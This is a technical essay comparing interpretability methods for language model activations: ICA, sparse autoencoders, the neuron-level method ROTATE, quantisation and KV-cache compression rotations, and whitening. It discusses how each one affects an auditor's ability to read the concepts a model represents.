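ICA's clearest advantage over an SAE is that it needs much less data. Google DeepMind trained each SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, on 4 to 16 billion tokens. ICA Lens uses a million activations per layer, thousands of times fewer. An auditor could refit ICA for a new model or a specialised set of texts that has no public SAE.

Liu and Han used two measurements from SAEBench to test whether ICA's axes are useful. For sparse probing, they split each ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative half, because the two sides can represent different things. ICA performed about as well as public SAEs in the three models. On one Gemma layer it also beat small Matryoshka SAEs, which learn an ordered dictionary whose first few latents give a rough reconstruction. This is good evidence that ICA concentrates information about known concepts in a few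 coordinates. PCA did worse, probably because of its choice of axes, since a full set of principal components contains the same information.

The results for isolating concepts are less certain. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), ICA outscored public SAEs when the experimenters removed a small or moderate number of features, but SAEs matched or overtook it when they removed more. ICA has fewer features, so removing the same number takes out a larger share. Splitting Gemma's 2,304 components gives 4,608 halves, and 500 is 11% of those but only about 3% of an SAE's 16,000 latents. On their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, Liu and Han note that removing 500 features also causes more unintended changes, and they do not present ICA as a replacement for large SAEs.

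ICA leads on TPP when few features are used, but Chanin found TPP hard to trust in that range, and Liu and Han cite that work as a reason for caution. Liu and Han also left Matryoshka SAEs out of their TPP comparison and included them only in sparse probing, although Karvonen and colleagues found that these SAEs scored best on TPP.

ICA and SAEs find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE latent with the most similar writing direction. In the audited sample, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, or an angle of about 65 degrees. That is far from a match but well above chance, since the closest of 16,000 random directions in Gemma's activation space would have a similarity of only about 0.09. The best-matched components reached 0.68 to 0.75. The worst were near 0.1, and their nearest SAE latents were inactive on the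 components' top examples.

ICA components and SAE latents also differ in how long they stay active across a passage. In a sentence about visiting a bank, one ICA component from GPT-2 stayed active around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked at a single token or a short span. The ICA component shows a persistent topic more clearly, but the SAE latents locate individual events more precisely.

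When an ICA component and an SAE latent match, an auditor can use each to check the other's label. Annotators called one Gemma component "female-centred narrative", while Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE latents, described the nearest latent as positive affirmations and encouragement. The latent scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese. It scored 77 when the person was a man, and 41 when his interests were also changed to cars, football and video games. Encouragement alone does not explain these differences, but "female-centred" may not be quite right either, because changing the interests lowered the score more than changing the person's sex.

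### Taking individual neurons apart

Kurtosis can also help interpret a model without running it on any text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this with a method called ROTATE. A neuron's weights include vectors that determine what it responds to and a vector that it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying one of these vectors, w, by the matrix U that the model uses to predict the next token gives a number for every token in the vocabulary:

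z = wU

z has high kurtosis if a few tokens have very large values and the rest have small ones. Avrahamy and colleagues first checked whether this is a sign of a coherent concept, using neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that other researchers had already found to promote one concept each. The median such neuron had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

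Most neurons mix several concepts. ROTATE therefore looks for a vector v that is close to w but has higher kurtosis. It minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and staying close to the neuron. The program gets v by reflecting w:

v = w(I − 2hᵀh/‖h‖²)

Here h is a row vector that the program learns. After finding one such direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the program masks the tokens with the most extreme values and searches again. It does this 50 times for each weight vector. One neuron in Gemma-2-2B responds in one direction to code and text about negative numbers, and in the other to phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its channels include one for "negative" and another for "until".

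To test a channel, a language model writes a description of it, then 40 passages that fit the description and 40 that don't. The channel counts as faithful if the neuron is significantly more active on the matching passages. The SAE baselines use the latents whose directions are most similar to the neuron's weights. This table shows the share of faithful channels for 100 neurons per layer, alongside the better of two SAE baselines.

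| Model and layer | ROTATE | SAE latents | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE does best in every row, but the comparison favours it somewhat because it fits each neuron individually, whereas the SAEs learned to reconstruct the residual stream. The test is also fairly lenient, since about a fifth of random channels pass. In both Gemma layers, more than half of ROTATE's channels fail.

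A second test measured how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. A judge saw a text that activated the neuron and picked the matching channel description from five. It was right 49 to 60% of the time with ROTATE, compared with 36 to 49% for SAE latents and 20% for guessing. These results come from layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary, which is why Avrahamy and colleagues chose them. In five other layers, ROTATE scored 36 to 44%.

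ROTATE also shows how searching for high kurtosis can go wrong. The search often converged on glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training and whose embeddings have extreme lengths. These tokens produce very high kurtosis without representing a useful concept, so the researchers had to mask them in advance. The method also misses anything that does not correspond to words in the vocabulary, such as neurons that track a token's position or regulate the model's confidence.

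Avrahamy and colleagues tried FastICA as an alternative and got results close to chance, with a faithfulness of 0.25 and a coverage score of 0.18. But this is weak evidence against ICA Lens. They applied FastICA to the embeddings of tokens similar to each neuron's weights, and tested it on a small sample of neurons. ICA Lens uses a million activations from running text to find axes that describe a whole layer.

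Despite its name, ROTATE does not produce a basis of that kind, because each neuron gets its own channels, which need not be perpendicular to one another or match those of any other neuron. The reflection is only a way to search for a direction, since for any v of the same length as w, setting h = w − v gives a reflection that turns w into v. Applying it to the other neurons would have no particular meaning. A layer of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, so finding 50 channels for one weight vector per neuron would give an auditor about 460,000 directions to examine, compared with at most 2,304 from ICA.

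## Is the best rotation for compression also the easiest to read?

JPEG converts colours to YCbCr so that it can store them in fewer bits. Engineers now rotate language model activations for the same reason, so we can compare axes that compress well with axes that people can read. Some of these rotations spread each activation evenly over its coordinates, while PCA concentrates the variance in a few.

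### How one large coordinate wastes precision

Quantisation stores each number as one of a small set of levels. Four bits allow 16 levels. To keep the arithmetic fast, a group of coordinates usually shares one scale, and the largest coordinate in the group sets it. A common scheme uses levels from −7 to 7 steps, where

step = largest magnitude / 7

For the activation (8, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2), the outlier 8 raises the step to 1.14. The other three coordinates are all less than half a step from zero, so they round to zero.

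A Hadamard rotation avoids this by mixing all the coordinates with weights of equal size. The four-by-four version is

H = ½ [[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, −1, 1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, −1, −1, 1]]

The rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Both vectors have length 8, but the rotation halves the largest coordinate and therefore the quantization step. This gives the same precision as adding one bit per coordinate.

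The activation with the small values becomes (4.2, 3.5, 4.3, 4.0), and the rounding step falls to 0.61. Rounding these numbers and rotating them back gives (8.29, 0.31, −0.31, 0.31). The small values are still inaccurate, but they no longer become zero, and the total squared error falls from 0.38 to 0.13.

The gain can be larger in a real model. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, measured the ratio of the largest coordinate to the root-mean-square coordinate across 3,072 activations of 2,048 coordinates each. A Hadamard rotation cut this ratio from 28 to 5, a gain of about 2.5 bits. But H also turns (4, 4, 4, 4) back into (8, 0, 0, 0), so a fixed Hadamard rotation can create an outlier. Many methods therefore flip the signs of randomly chosen coordinates first, which makes such an outlier unlikely for any activation.

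### Rotating a model without changing its output

Because HᵀH = I, a rotation cancels inside a linear layer with weights W, as *ButterflyQuant* (2025) sets out:

Wx = (WHᵀ)(Hx)

If H is a rotation matrix, an engineer can replace a layer's weights W with WHᵀ, feed the layer rotated activations and get the same output. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the whole residual stream. Many language models divide each activation by its length before a layer reads it, and a rotation does not change that length. Once the engineer moves the learned rescaling that follows this division into the neighbouring weights, one rotation can be applied to the entire stream without adding computation when the model runs.

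A rotation cannot pass through a neuron's nonlinearity in the same way. QuaRot therefore computes the neurons as usual and then applies a fast Hadamard rotation, so an auditor could still read the original neurons before that step. With its weights, activations and KV cache in 4 bits, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy.

QuaRot (2024) uses random rotations. SpinQuant (2024) trains them instead, which *DFRot* (2024) reports brings significant improvements across several datasets. Later work has made the training much faster. For Llama 3 70B with everything in 4 bits, *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) reports a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5.63 after less than 12 minutes of calibration. DartQuant, an earlier method, took 111 minutes and reached a worse perplexity of 7.55.

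However, training the rotation doesn't always help. *PLoQ* (2026) treats the leading principal directions separately and rotates only the part it stores in low precision. On Llama 3.2 1B, its best trained rotation gave a perplexity of 11.608, slightly worse than the 11.595 from a random one. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), a trained rotation improved the perplexity of Qwen3 1.7B from 10.86 to 10.62 but lowered its accuracy at retrieving information by 3.6 percentage points.

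The best rotation for compression also depends on the hardware's number format. Integer levels are evenly spaced, whereas 4-bit floating-point levels are denser near zero and so handle outliers better. Jokar found that a Hadamard rotation improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 6.2 dB with 4-bit integers but by only 2.8 dB with 4-bit floating point. Jokar also reports that in MXFP4, a format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a power-of-two scale, QuaRot's rotation of the whole stream scored 6.4 points below plain rounding, while rotations confined to small blocks helped. The trained model's concepts are the same whichever chip runs it, so there is no particular reason to expect a rotation chosen to suit the chip to align with them.

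### Compressing the attention cache as JPEG compresses a picture

PCA is useful when an encoder can give different coordinates different numbers of bits. In language models, it is mainly used this way to compress the key-value (KV) cache. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the content they receive. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes 128 MiB for every thousand tokens, so a long conversation can fill several gigabytes.

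*KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) presents KVTC, a method that follows much the same steps as JPEG. KVTC stacks the keys from many heads and layers into one long vector, does the same for the values, and fits PCA to each. It then allocates bits to the components and applies DEFLATE, a lossless compressor. It leaves the first four tokens and the latest 128 uncompressed because the model's attention depends heavily on them.

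A classical rule for a component with variance σ² gives it

bits = ½ log₂(σ²/λ)

if σ² exceeds λ, and none otherwise. The total budget determines λ. KVTC searches for its allocation by computer, but the result has the same pattern, with fewer bits for later components and none for many of the last ones.

In the toy layer, the principal components had variances of 1.6 and 0.4. If λ is 0.4, the first gets one bit and the second gets none. The compressed activation then contains only a rough value for politeness plus temperature, so nobody can tell from it whether a text was polite or hot. The two features had the same variance, but the difference between them was the smaller component, so compression discarded it.

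KVTC makes the cache about 20 times smaller while keeping scores on general tasks within one point of the original, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Scores drop more on harder tasks. At a similar compression ratio, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on programming problems fell from 36.7 to 31.6, though it fell only to 36.5 when the cache was compressed 9 to 11 times.

Staniszewski and Łańcucki also found that keys from different heads usually have cosine similarities below 0.2 until a rotation aligns them. Attention compares queries with keys through dot products, which stay the same if both are rotated together. Apart from position encoding, little in training therefore pushes two heads toward the same axes. This is further evidence that some of a network's coordinates are arbitrary. It also means that PCA can remove redundancy between heads without showing what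 either head represents.

### Measuring what the model uses

Chroma subsampling removes detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. The KV cache can be compressed in a similar way, by judging errors by their effect on the rest of the network. In *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) calculated how rounding errors in keys and values affect the output of attention. An error in one coordinate of a key matters in proportion to the square of the query's matching coordinate. They therefore replace σ² in the rule for allocating bits with wσ². For keys, w is the average of that square over a sample of text. For values, w depends on the weights that map them to the layer's output.

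Their method made the cache 5.8 times smaller with no statistically detectable loss in any of 18 comparisons on two models. At about sevenfold compression, the version that used variance alone deteriorated sharply on long texts, while the full method stayed close to the original. Variance is therefore an imperfect guide even to what the model uses. The weights w are a better guide, but they are averages over ordinary text, so a coordinate that matters only after a rare trigger could still get very few bits.

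*DCKV* (Maximov, Merkelov and colleagues, 2026) starts from PCA axes, then trains the transform and the rounding steps to use few bits while preserving the model's next-token predictions. Qwen3.5-2B lost at most 1.8 points on three sets of long-text tasks when its cache was made more than 55 times smaller, and at most 3.6 points at more than 100 times smaller. These compression ratios are much higher than KVTC's, but they come from a single small model.

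Maximov and colleagues compared a purely linear version with the PCA axes it started from to see what training contributed. At nearly the same size, the trained version scored 3.0 points higher on RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning over long texts. Some of this gain may come from the rounding steps, which training also changed. Still, training improved on PCA when the researchers judged compression by the model's output.

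The averages also hide large losses on particular tasks. At more than 55 times compression, the score for finding a passage in English text fell by 10 points. An auditor may be looking for such exceptions to the average.

### Compression and ICA pull in different directions

Jokar explains why compression sometimes favours PCA and sometimes nearly the opposite. An encoder that can choose the number of bits for each coordinate benefits from unequal variances, which PCA produces. When the coordinates in a group share a scale and get equal bits, the error depends on the largest one, so it is best to make them all the same size. If every activation resembled (8, 0, 0, 0), an encoder that can choose its bits would keep those axes and give all its bits to the first coordinate, while one with equal bits and a shared scale would rotate to (4, 4, 4, 4).

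During training, *ConQuR* (2026) rotates activations towards corners, points like (4, 4, 4, 4) where all coordinates have the same magnitude. The original form is usually easier to read. If the 8 in (8, 0, 0, 0) measured politeness, an auditor could read it from one coordinate before the rotation but would have to combine four afterwards.

ICA looks for coordinates with high kurtosis, and spreading rotations lower it. A Hadamard rotation of n coordinates gives each input a weight of ±1/√n in every output. If the inputs are independent, with variance one and excess kurtosis κ, each output has an excess kurtosis of

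n × κ × (1/√n)⁴ = κ/n

For κ = 17, as in the toy layer, mixing four such features gives 4.25 and mixing 4,096 gives 0.004. The effect is similar in real models. *Qift* (2026) reports that a Hadamard rotation reduced average excess kurtosis from 5.164 to 0.00384 across the 224 linear modules of Llama 2 7B, and from 2.057 to 0.0387 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) reports lower kurtosis after rotation in the weights of Qwen models of five sizes.

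A nearly Gaussian coordinate can still belong to a highly structured activation. *QAM-W* (2026) notes that a rotation does not by itself make coordinates Gaussian or independent. A rotation also loses no information, so ICA could in principle recover sparse features from the rotated activations. But each coordinate read alone would look much like a random mixture.

*KurTail* (2025) comes closest to running ICA in reverse, because it trains the rotation to reduce kurtosis. In the whitened toy layer, this would turn the axes to 45 degrees from the features, so each axis would mix the two features equally. For sparse, independent features, the rotation chosen for quantisation is therefore the worst one for separating concepts.

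PCA conflicts less directly with readability. It can find a meaningful axis when the concept of interest accounts for most of the variance, as in the experiments on the Assistant Axis, but the compression objective does not reward finding one.

### Can an auditor still read a compressed model?

No one seems to have directly measured how readable QuaRot's or KVTC's axes are. A suitable test would apply automated interpretability and sparse probing to the coordinates before and after rotation. Indirect evidence suggests that rotations that spread activations across coordinates make them harder to read, since Bau and colleagues detected 80% fewer concepts after randomly rotating a layer of neurons. The loss might be smaller in a language model's residual stream, where the original coordinates already performed poorly in sparse probing.

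The closest experiment tested rounding without rotation. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of two language models, then read their activations with SAEs trained on the original models. A latent counted as surviving if its activity across the same tokens correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the original model. With 7-bit weights, Gemma-2-2B's perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of its active latents did not survive. With 6-bit weights, perplexity was 4% worse and only 51.3% of active latents survived. Most of the others were blurred, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9.

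This result shows that good predictions don't guarantee that earlier descriptions of a model's features still hold. It doesn't show that the compressed model is harder to interpret, because it measures whether an old dictionary still fits, and a new SAE might fit well. Plain rounding is also cruder than the methods engineers use at 4 bits.

Rotation itself need not cause an auditor any trouble. For a reading direction r,

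rᵀx = (Hr)ᵀ(Hx)

so rotating r along with the activation gives exactly the same measurement. A company can run a model in the basis that suits its chips while an auditor inspects it in another. Rounding is what the auditor cannot undo, and Duan found that it affected weak features most. Among the quarter of Gemma's latents with the lowest peak activity, only 5% survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. An auditor therefore has good reason to examine the quantised model that people will use, even if the full-precision original has already passed inspection.

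## Does whitening help a sparse autoencoder?

Whitening might help an SAE pick out concepts, although it does not do so by itself. Researchers who fitted sparse codes to photographs in the 1990s routinely whitened the images first. In the most direct test on language models, whitening made known concepts easier to detect from a single latent but made reconstruction worse. The evidence that whitening isolates those concepts is much weaker.

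### Why equal variances might help

SAE training mainly reduces squared error, and a direction with variance λ can contribute up to about λ to that error. Leaving 10% of the variance unexplained in a direction with variance 100 adds as much error as ignoring ten directions with variance 1. Because an SAE can use only a few latents at a time, training strongly favors using them for high-variance directions, whatever those directions represent.

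Variance also affects how quickly a model learns. When a linear model learns by gradient descent, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance along that direction. Training is stable only if η is less than 2 divided by the largest variance, so a direction with a hundredth of that variance needs roughly a hundred times as many steps. After whitening, all directions have variance 1 and improve at the same rate. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because SAEs are nonlinear and their usual optimiser adjusts the step size for each weight.

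Whitening also makes massive activations less extreme. In the earlier example, one token in 100 lay 50 units from the rest along a single direction, while ordinary tokens lay about one unit from their average. Whitening reduces the outlier's distance along that direction to about 10 units. With 2,304 whitened coordinates, an ordinary token lies about √2,304 = 48 units from the average, so the outlier hardly stands out.

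Whitening does not determine a unique rotation, but the choice of rotation matters little for a sparse autoencoder. Each latent takes all the coordinates as input, so it can learn any direction in the whitened space.

### Training in whitened coordinates

Sarawatula and Klindt (some later papers spell the first name Saraswatula) fitted the whitening transform once, before training, and then kept it fixed. The encoder reads the whitened activation z instead of x, and the decoder rebuilds it as ẑ. The program then reverses the whitening:

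x̂ = U Λ^(1/2) ẑ + μ

The sparsity penalty applies to latents that the SAE computes from whitened coordinates, but the program measures the error after converting the output back. Ignoring the small constant that stabilises the division, this error is

‖x − x̂‖² = λ₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + λ₂(z₂ − ẑ₂)² + …

The error is weighted by the original variances, so high-variance directions still dominate it. Whitening equalises the variances only in the encoder's input. An ordinary SAE could also absorb the whitening matrix into its encoder weights and the inverse into its decoder weights. The whitened SAE can therefore compute nothing new, apart from changing the scale on which latents compete or incur a penalty. Any benefit has to come from that scale or from the solutions that training finds.

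Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used three penalty strengths for ReLU SAEs and 80 or 160 active latents for Top-K SAEs. These settings give 20 matched pairs, 12 ReLU and 8 Top-K, although they count 40 configurations in the text. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, using the same data in the same order for both SAEs in a pair.

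| Measurement | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR (N = 20) | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP (N = 20) | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The differences were statistically significant except for SCR and TPP in the Top-K SAEs.

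The most convincing result is for Top-K SAEs, where whitening cut the error rate of a one-latent sparse probe from 24.6% to 19.1%. The Top-K SAEs with and without whitening have the same target number of active latents. ReLU SAEs may differ in sparsity, because whitening changes the size of the latents and therefore how strongly a given penalty acts. Some of the ReLU gains could come from that difference.

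Sarawatula and Klindt report that whitening improves TPP for ReLU SAEs by 372%, from 0.021 to 0.098, but this is still below the 0.141 of an ordinary Top-K SAE. SCR follows the same pattern, with whitened ReLU SAEs at 0.271 and ordinary Top-K SAEs at 0.311. Whitening seems to partly fix a weakness in ReLU SAEs, and an auditor could gain more by choosing Top-K instead. Chanin's results are another reason not to rely on SCR or TPP.

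Whitening also raised the share of variance left unexplained by about a fifth for ReLU SAEs and a quarter for Top-K SAEs. This is a real loss in reconstruction accuracy, though an auditor who only wants to detect concepts may accept it. The small p-values show that the pattern holds across these SAEs, but the SAEs all come from two layers of two small models.

### Does the simulation explain the gain?

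Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the improvement to easier optimisation and support this with a noiseless simulation. They mixed two heavy-tailed sources into two coordinates and tried 1,024 angles for each of two dictionary directions, more than a million pairs. For each pair, they measured how sparse the code was and how closely the directions matched the true ones. Before whitening, the sparsest pairs could match the true directions poorly, but after whitening, sparsity and accuracy peaked together.

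This is close to what ICA theory predicts. With two sources and two coordinates, whitening leaves a single angle to find, and seeking sparsity is one way to seek non-Gaussian coordinates. The problem is different for an SAE with 16,384 latents for Pythia's 768 coordinates, because its directions cannot all be perpendicular even after whitening. The simulation also evaluated a grid of answers without training an SAE, so it did not test how easily one would reach them. Sarawatula and Klindt leave measurements of this kind on real activations to future work.

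Sparsity can favor the true directions even without whitening. In the toy layer, each feature is active in 5% of texts. If a dictionary uses the true writing directions, the average total size of its latents is 0.45, compared with 0.59 for the principal axes. The lowest average that any pair of unit-length directions can reach is 0.44. The true directions come close to this minimum because most texts that activate any feature activate only one, and a single latent pointing the same way represents such an activation with the smallest total size. The mismatch in the simulation therefore depends on how its sources are distributed, and probably arises because both are usually nonzero at once.

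### The risk of amplifying noise

Whitening multiplies activations along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100. The encoder can then detect a rare feature in that direction more easily, but whitening also amplifies directions that hold only noise. You can't tell from the covariance matrix whether a direction holds a rare feature or only noise.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that their SAEs may use some of their capacity on noisy directions, which would help explain the worse reconstruction. The SAEs minimise an error that gives these directions little weight, so noise would have to worsen reconstruction mainly through the encoder. Outside SAE research, *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that whitening lowered a representation's stability score from 0.98 to 0.50, a drop it describes as consistent with amplified noise.

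The estimate of the covariance matrix is another source of error. Sarawatula and Klindt used 20,480 activations for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma, which is only about 14 for each of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates. If the activations were independent and roughly Gaussian, then by random matrix theory the true variances of Gemma's activations after whitening would range from about 1/(1 + √(2,304/32,768))² to 1/(1 − √(2,304/32,768))², or 0.6 to 1.9, instead of all equalling 1. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the errors may be larger. A bigger sample would largely solve this problem with little extra computation.

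The small sample matters more for rare behaviour. A feature that is active in one token in a million has about a 3% chance of appearing among 32,768 activations. If the feature never appears, the transform cannot reflect the variance it adds.

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (2021) proves that models with a fully connected first layer can generalise only from information in the dot products between training examples. Whitening removes some of that information. It removes all of it when there are no more examples than dimensions, because every pair of examples then looks equally unrelated. SAEs are far from that extreme, since they train on hundreds of millions of activations with a few thousand coordinates each.

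### Tests on other models and designs

In an independent experiment, Delisle and Tan whitened the activations of four models before training Top-K SAEs with 64 active latents. They measured reconstruction and each model's prediction error, but not concept detection. The table gives the fraction of variance left unexplained outside the first principal component, and each model's cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces its activations.

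| Model | Unexplained, standard | Unexplained, whitened | Cross-entropy, standard | Cross-entropy, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 4.114 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 | 0.218 | 3.196 | 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 | 0.196 | 2.505 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.200 | 3.042 | 3.041 |

Whitening raised total error in all four models, as Sarawatula and Klindt would expect. But the increase is misleading in Qwen, where the first component holds nearly all the variance. Error outside that component fell by 39%, and the model's predictions improved. About three-quarters of the whitened SAE's error lay along the first component, which carries almost no information about the text. In the other three models, whitening made little difference.

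Qwen's gain probably comes more from shrinking one direction with very large variance than from decorrelation. Before dividing, Delisle and Tan added a constant to every variance, equal to a ten-thousandth of the largest one. In Qwen, that constant is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so most of them kept nearly the same sizes relative to each other. The bypass SAE, which removes the first component and leaves the rest unchanged, did almost as well, with 0.202 unexplained.

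Vafaii, Rao, Klindt and colleagues (2026) also used whitened inputs with newer SAE designs. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, they whitened Gemma-2-2B activations with statistics from 500 million tokens and trained SAEs with up to 524,288 latents. The designs included Matryoshka SAEs and BatchTopK, which shares a budget of active latents across a batch of tokens. At the largest width, BatchTopK reached an accuracy of 0.773 in one-latent probing, about the same as Gemma Scope's SAE, with 1/160 as many training tokens. That is encouraging, but the two SAEs also differ in design and training data. We can't tell from this comparison how much whitening contributed, because every newly trained SAE in it received whitened inputs.

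No published test seems to compare concept detection with and without whitening in a model larger than Gemma-2-2B. Whitening has not become standard practice either. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on raw activations, while *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardizes activations to zero mean and unit variance without decorrelating them.

### Would a simpler correction do?

Whitening subtracts the mean as well as changing the covariance, and sometimes the mean is the main problem. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents that never activate, which researchers call dead. At the start of training, a latent with encoder weights w receives

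wᵀx = wᵀμ + wᵀ(x − μ)

If the mean μ is much larger than the variation around it, the first term determines whether the latent is active, and a latent that points away from the mean never is. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio of the mean's length to the overall standard deviation predicted initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for the two ways a latent can die.

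Subtracting the mean was enough at the middle layers of nearly all the models. In ESM3, a protein model, an SAE with 2,048 latents and centred inputs captured 100 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and uncentred inputs captured 73. Whitening was necessary for Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. After centring, 73% of the SAE's latents were still dead at the start of training, but whitening reduced this to zero.

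*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) likewise found more dead latents in the parts of Llama-3.1-8B where fewer directions hold most of the variance. Its remedy is to initialize the latents in the high-variance directions and leave the activations unchanged. Simon and colleagues found that this worked less clearly than whitening in the most extreme cases.

Dead latents are probably not the main explanation for Sarawatula and Klindt's results, since centring changed little in the Pythia models that Simon and colleagues tested. But a comparison with centring alone would have shown how much decorrelation adds.

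Token length offers another explanation. In an ordinary SAE, a token with a long activation produces large latent values even if it matches their directions poorly. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed the encoder's score for a latent with direction w to

score = e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w) + bias

after centring x, where a and b are learned. An ordinary SAE corresponds to a = 1, and a = 0 ignores length. When a single value of a applied to all latents, training settled on about 0.26. In Qwen3-8B, a version with a separate exponent for each latent raised one-latent probing accuracy from 0.667 to 0.813 with almost identical reconstruction. The improvement in Gemma-2-2B was only about 3 percentage points, and the method did worse on sentiment, perhaps because length carries useful information there.

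Whitening probably provides part of this benefit, because it shrinks the directions that make some activations so long. Naihin and Stambler also tested whether easier optimisation could explain their gain. They reweighted the ordinary SAE's loss so that tokens with long and short activations affected training equally, but this closed only 2 to 7% of the gap. The result is some evidence against Sarawatula and Klindt's explanation, although the experiment balanced activations of different lengths rather than directions of different variance.

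In the same experiments, the new encoder was much better at matching a single latent to a known concept, but its latents were no easier to describe. Language models judged about 20% of latents interpretable with either kind of encoder.

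## What goes wrong when concepts occur together?

PCA, whitening and ICA all return uncorrelated coordinates, but concepts in text are often correlated. Polite text tends to be formal, for example. Coordinates that measured politeness and formality accurately would be correlated too, so a method that requires zero correlation can't return them. Sparse autoencoders don't have this requirement and work better, though they also mix concepts that occur together. Using labels or experiments on the network to choose the axes is more dependable, but then the auditor has to know what to look for.

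### A clean basis that PCA mixes

In a simple example, a layer's first coordinate is exactly politeness, s₁, and its second is exactly formality, s₂. The two writing directions are perpendicular, each feature has variance one, and the features have a moderate correlation of 0.3. If each concept were either present or absent, and each appeared in 5% of texts, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that about a third of polite texts were also formal.

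This basis needs no improvement, but PCA changes it anyway. The covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.3], [0.3, 1]]

and its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two directions:

first principal coordinate = 0.707 (s₁ + s₂), with variance 1.3

second principal coordinate = 0.707 (s₁ − s₂), with variance 0.7

In the earlier toy layer, PCA failed because the writing directions were not perpendicular. Here they are perpendicular, and the correlation alone makes PCA fail. Any nonzero correlation ρ gives the same axes, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so even a correlation of 0.01 would produce the sum and the difference, given enough data to estimate them. Unequal variances reduce the effect. If politeness had variance 2 and formality variance 1, the leading axis would lie about 20 degrees from politeness instead of 45.

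ICA cannot fix this. Whitening shrinks the sum and stretches the difference, which leaves the two writing directions about 107 degrees apart. ICA can then only rotate its axes, which stay perpendicular, so it can align with one feature but not both.

At this level of correlation, though, decorrelation itself does fairly little harm. If the axes split the error evenly, each is about 9 degrees away from its concept. Each coordinate then correlates at 0.99 with its own concept and at 0.15 with the other, whereas the first principal coordinate correlates at 0.81 with both. If the features correlate at 0.8, an even split gives 0.89 and 0.45, which an auditor would notice. ICA may do worse than an even split because it selects the most non-Gaussian coordinates.

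The correlation between politeness and formality comes from the sample of texts, so a balanced sample would remove it. Lu and colleagues did something similar for the Assistant Axis by giving every role the same questions. But balancing a sample requires knowing which concepts to balance.

### What theory rules out

Image researchers call this problem disentanglement. They want a network to recover the factors behind a picture, such as an object's size and colour, from unlabelled pictures alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can do this in general, even when the factors are independent.

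Their argument starts with two or more independent factors z. Infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, while making every entry of f(z) depend on every entry of z. A world built from the factors f(z) could therefore produce the same pictures as one built from z. A method that uses only the pictures has to give the same answer in both worlds, so it mixes the factors in at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not help.

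For two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance, f can be a rotation by 45 degrees, the familiar case in which ICA fails. If at most one factor is Gaussian, f has to be nonlinear. ICA avoids the problem in that case because it assumes that activations are linear mixtures of the factors, which rules out a nonlinear f. Unsupervised methods can therefore still work, but their success depends on assumptions about how the network combines its features.

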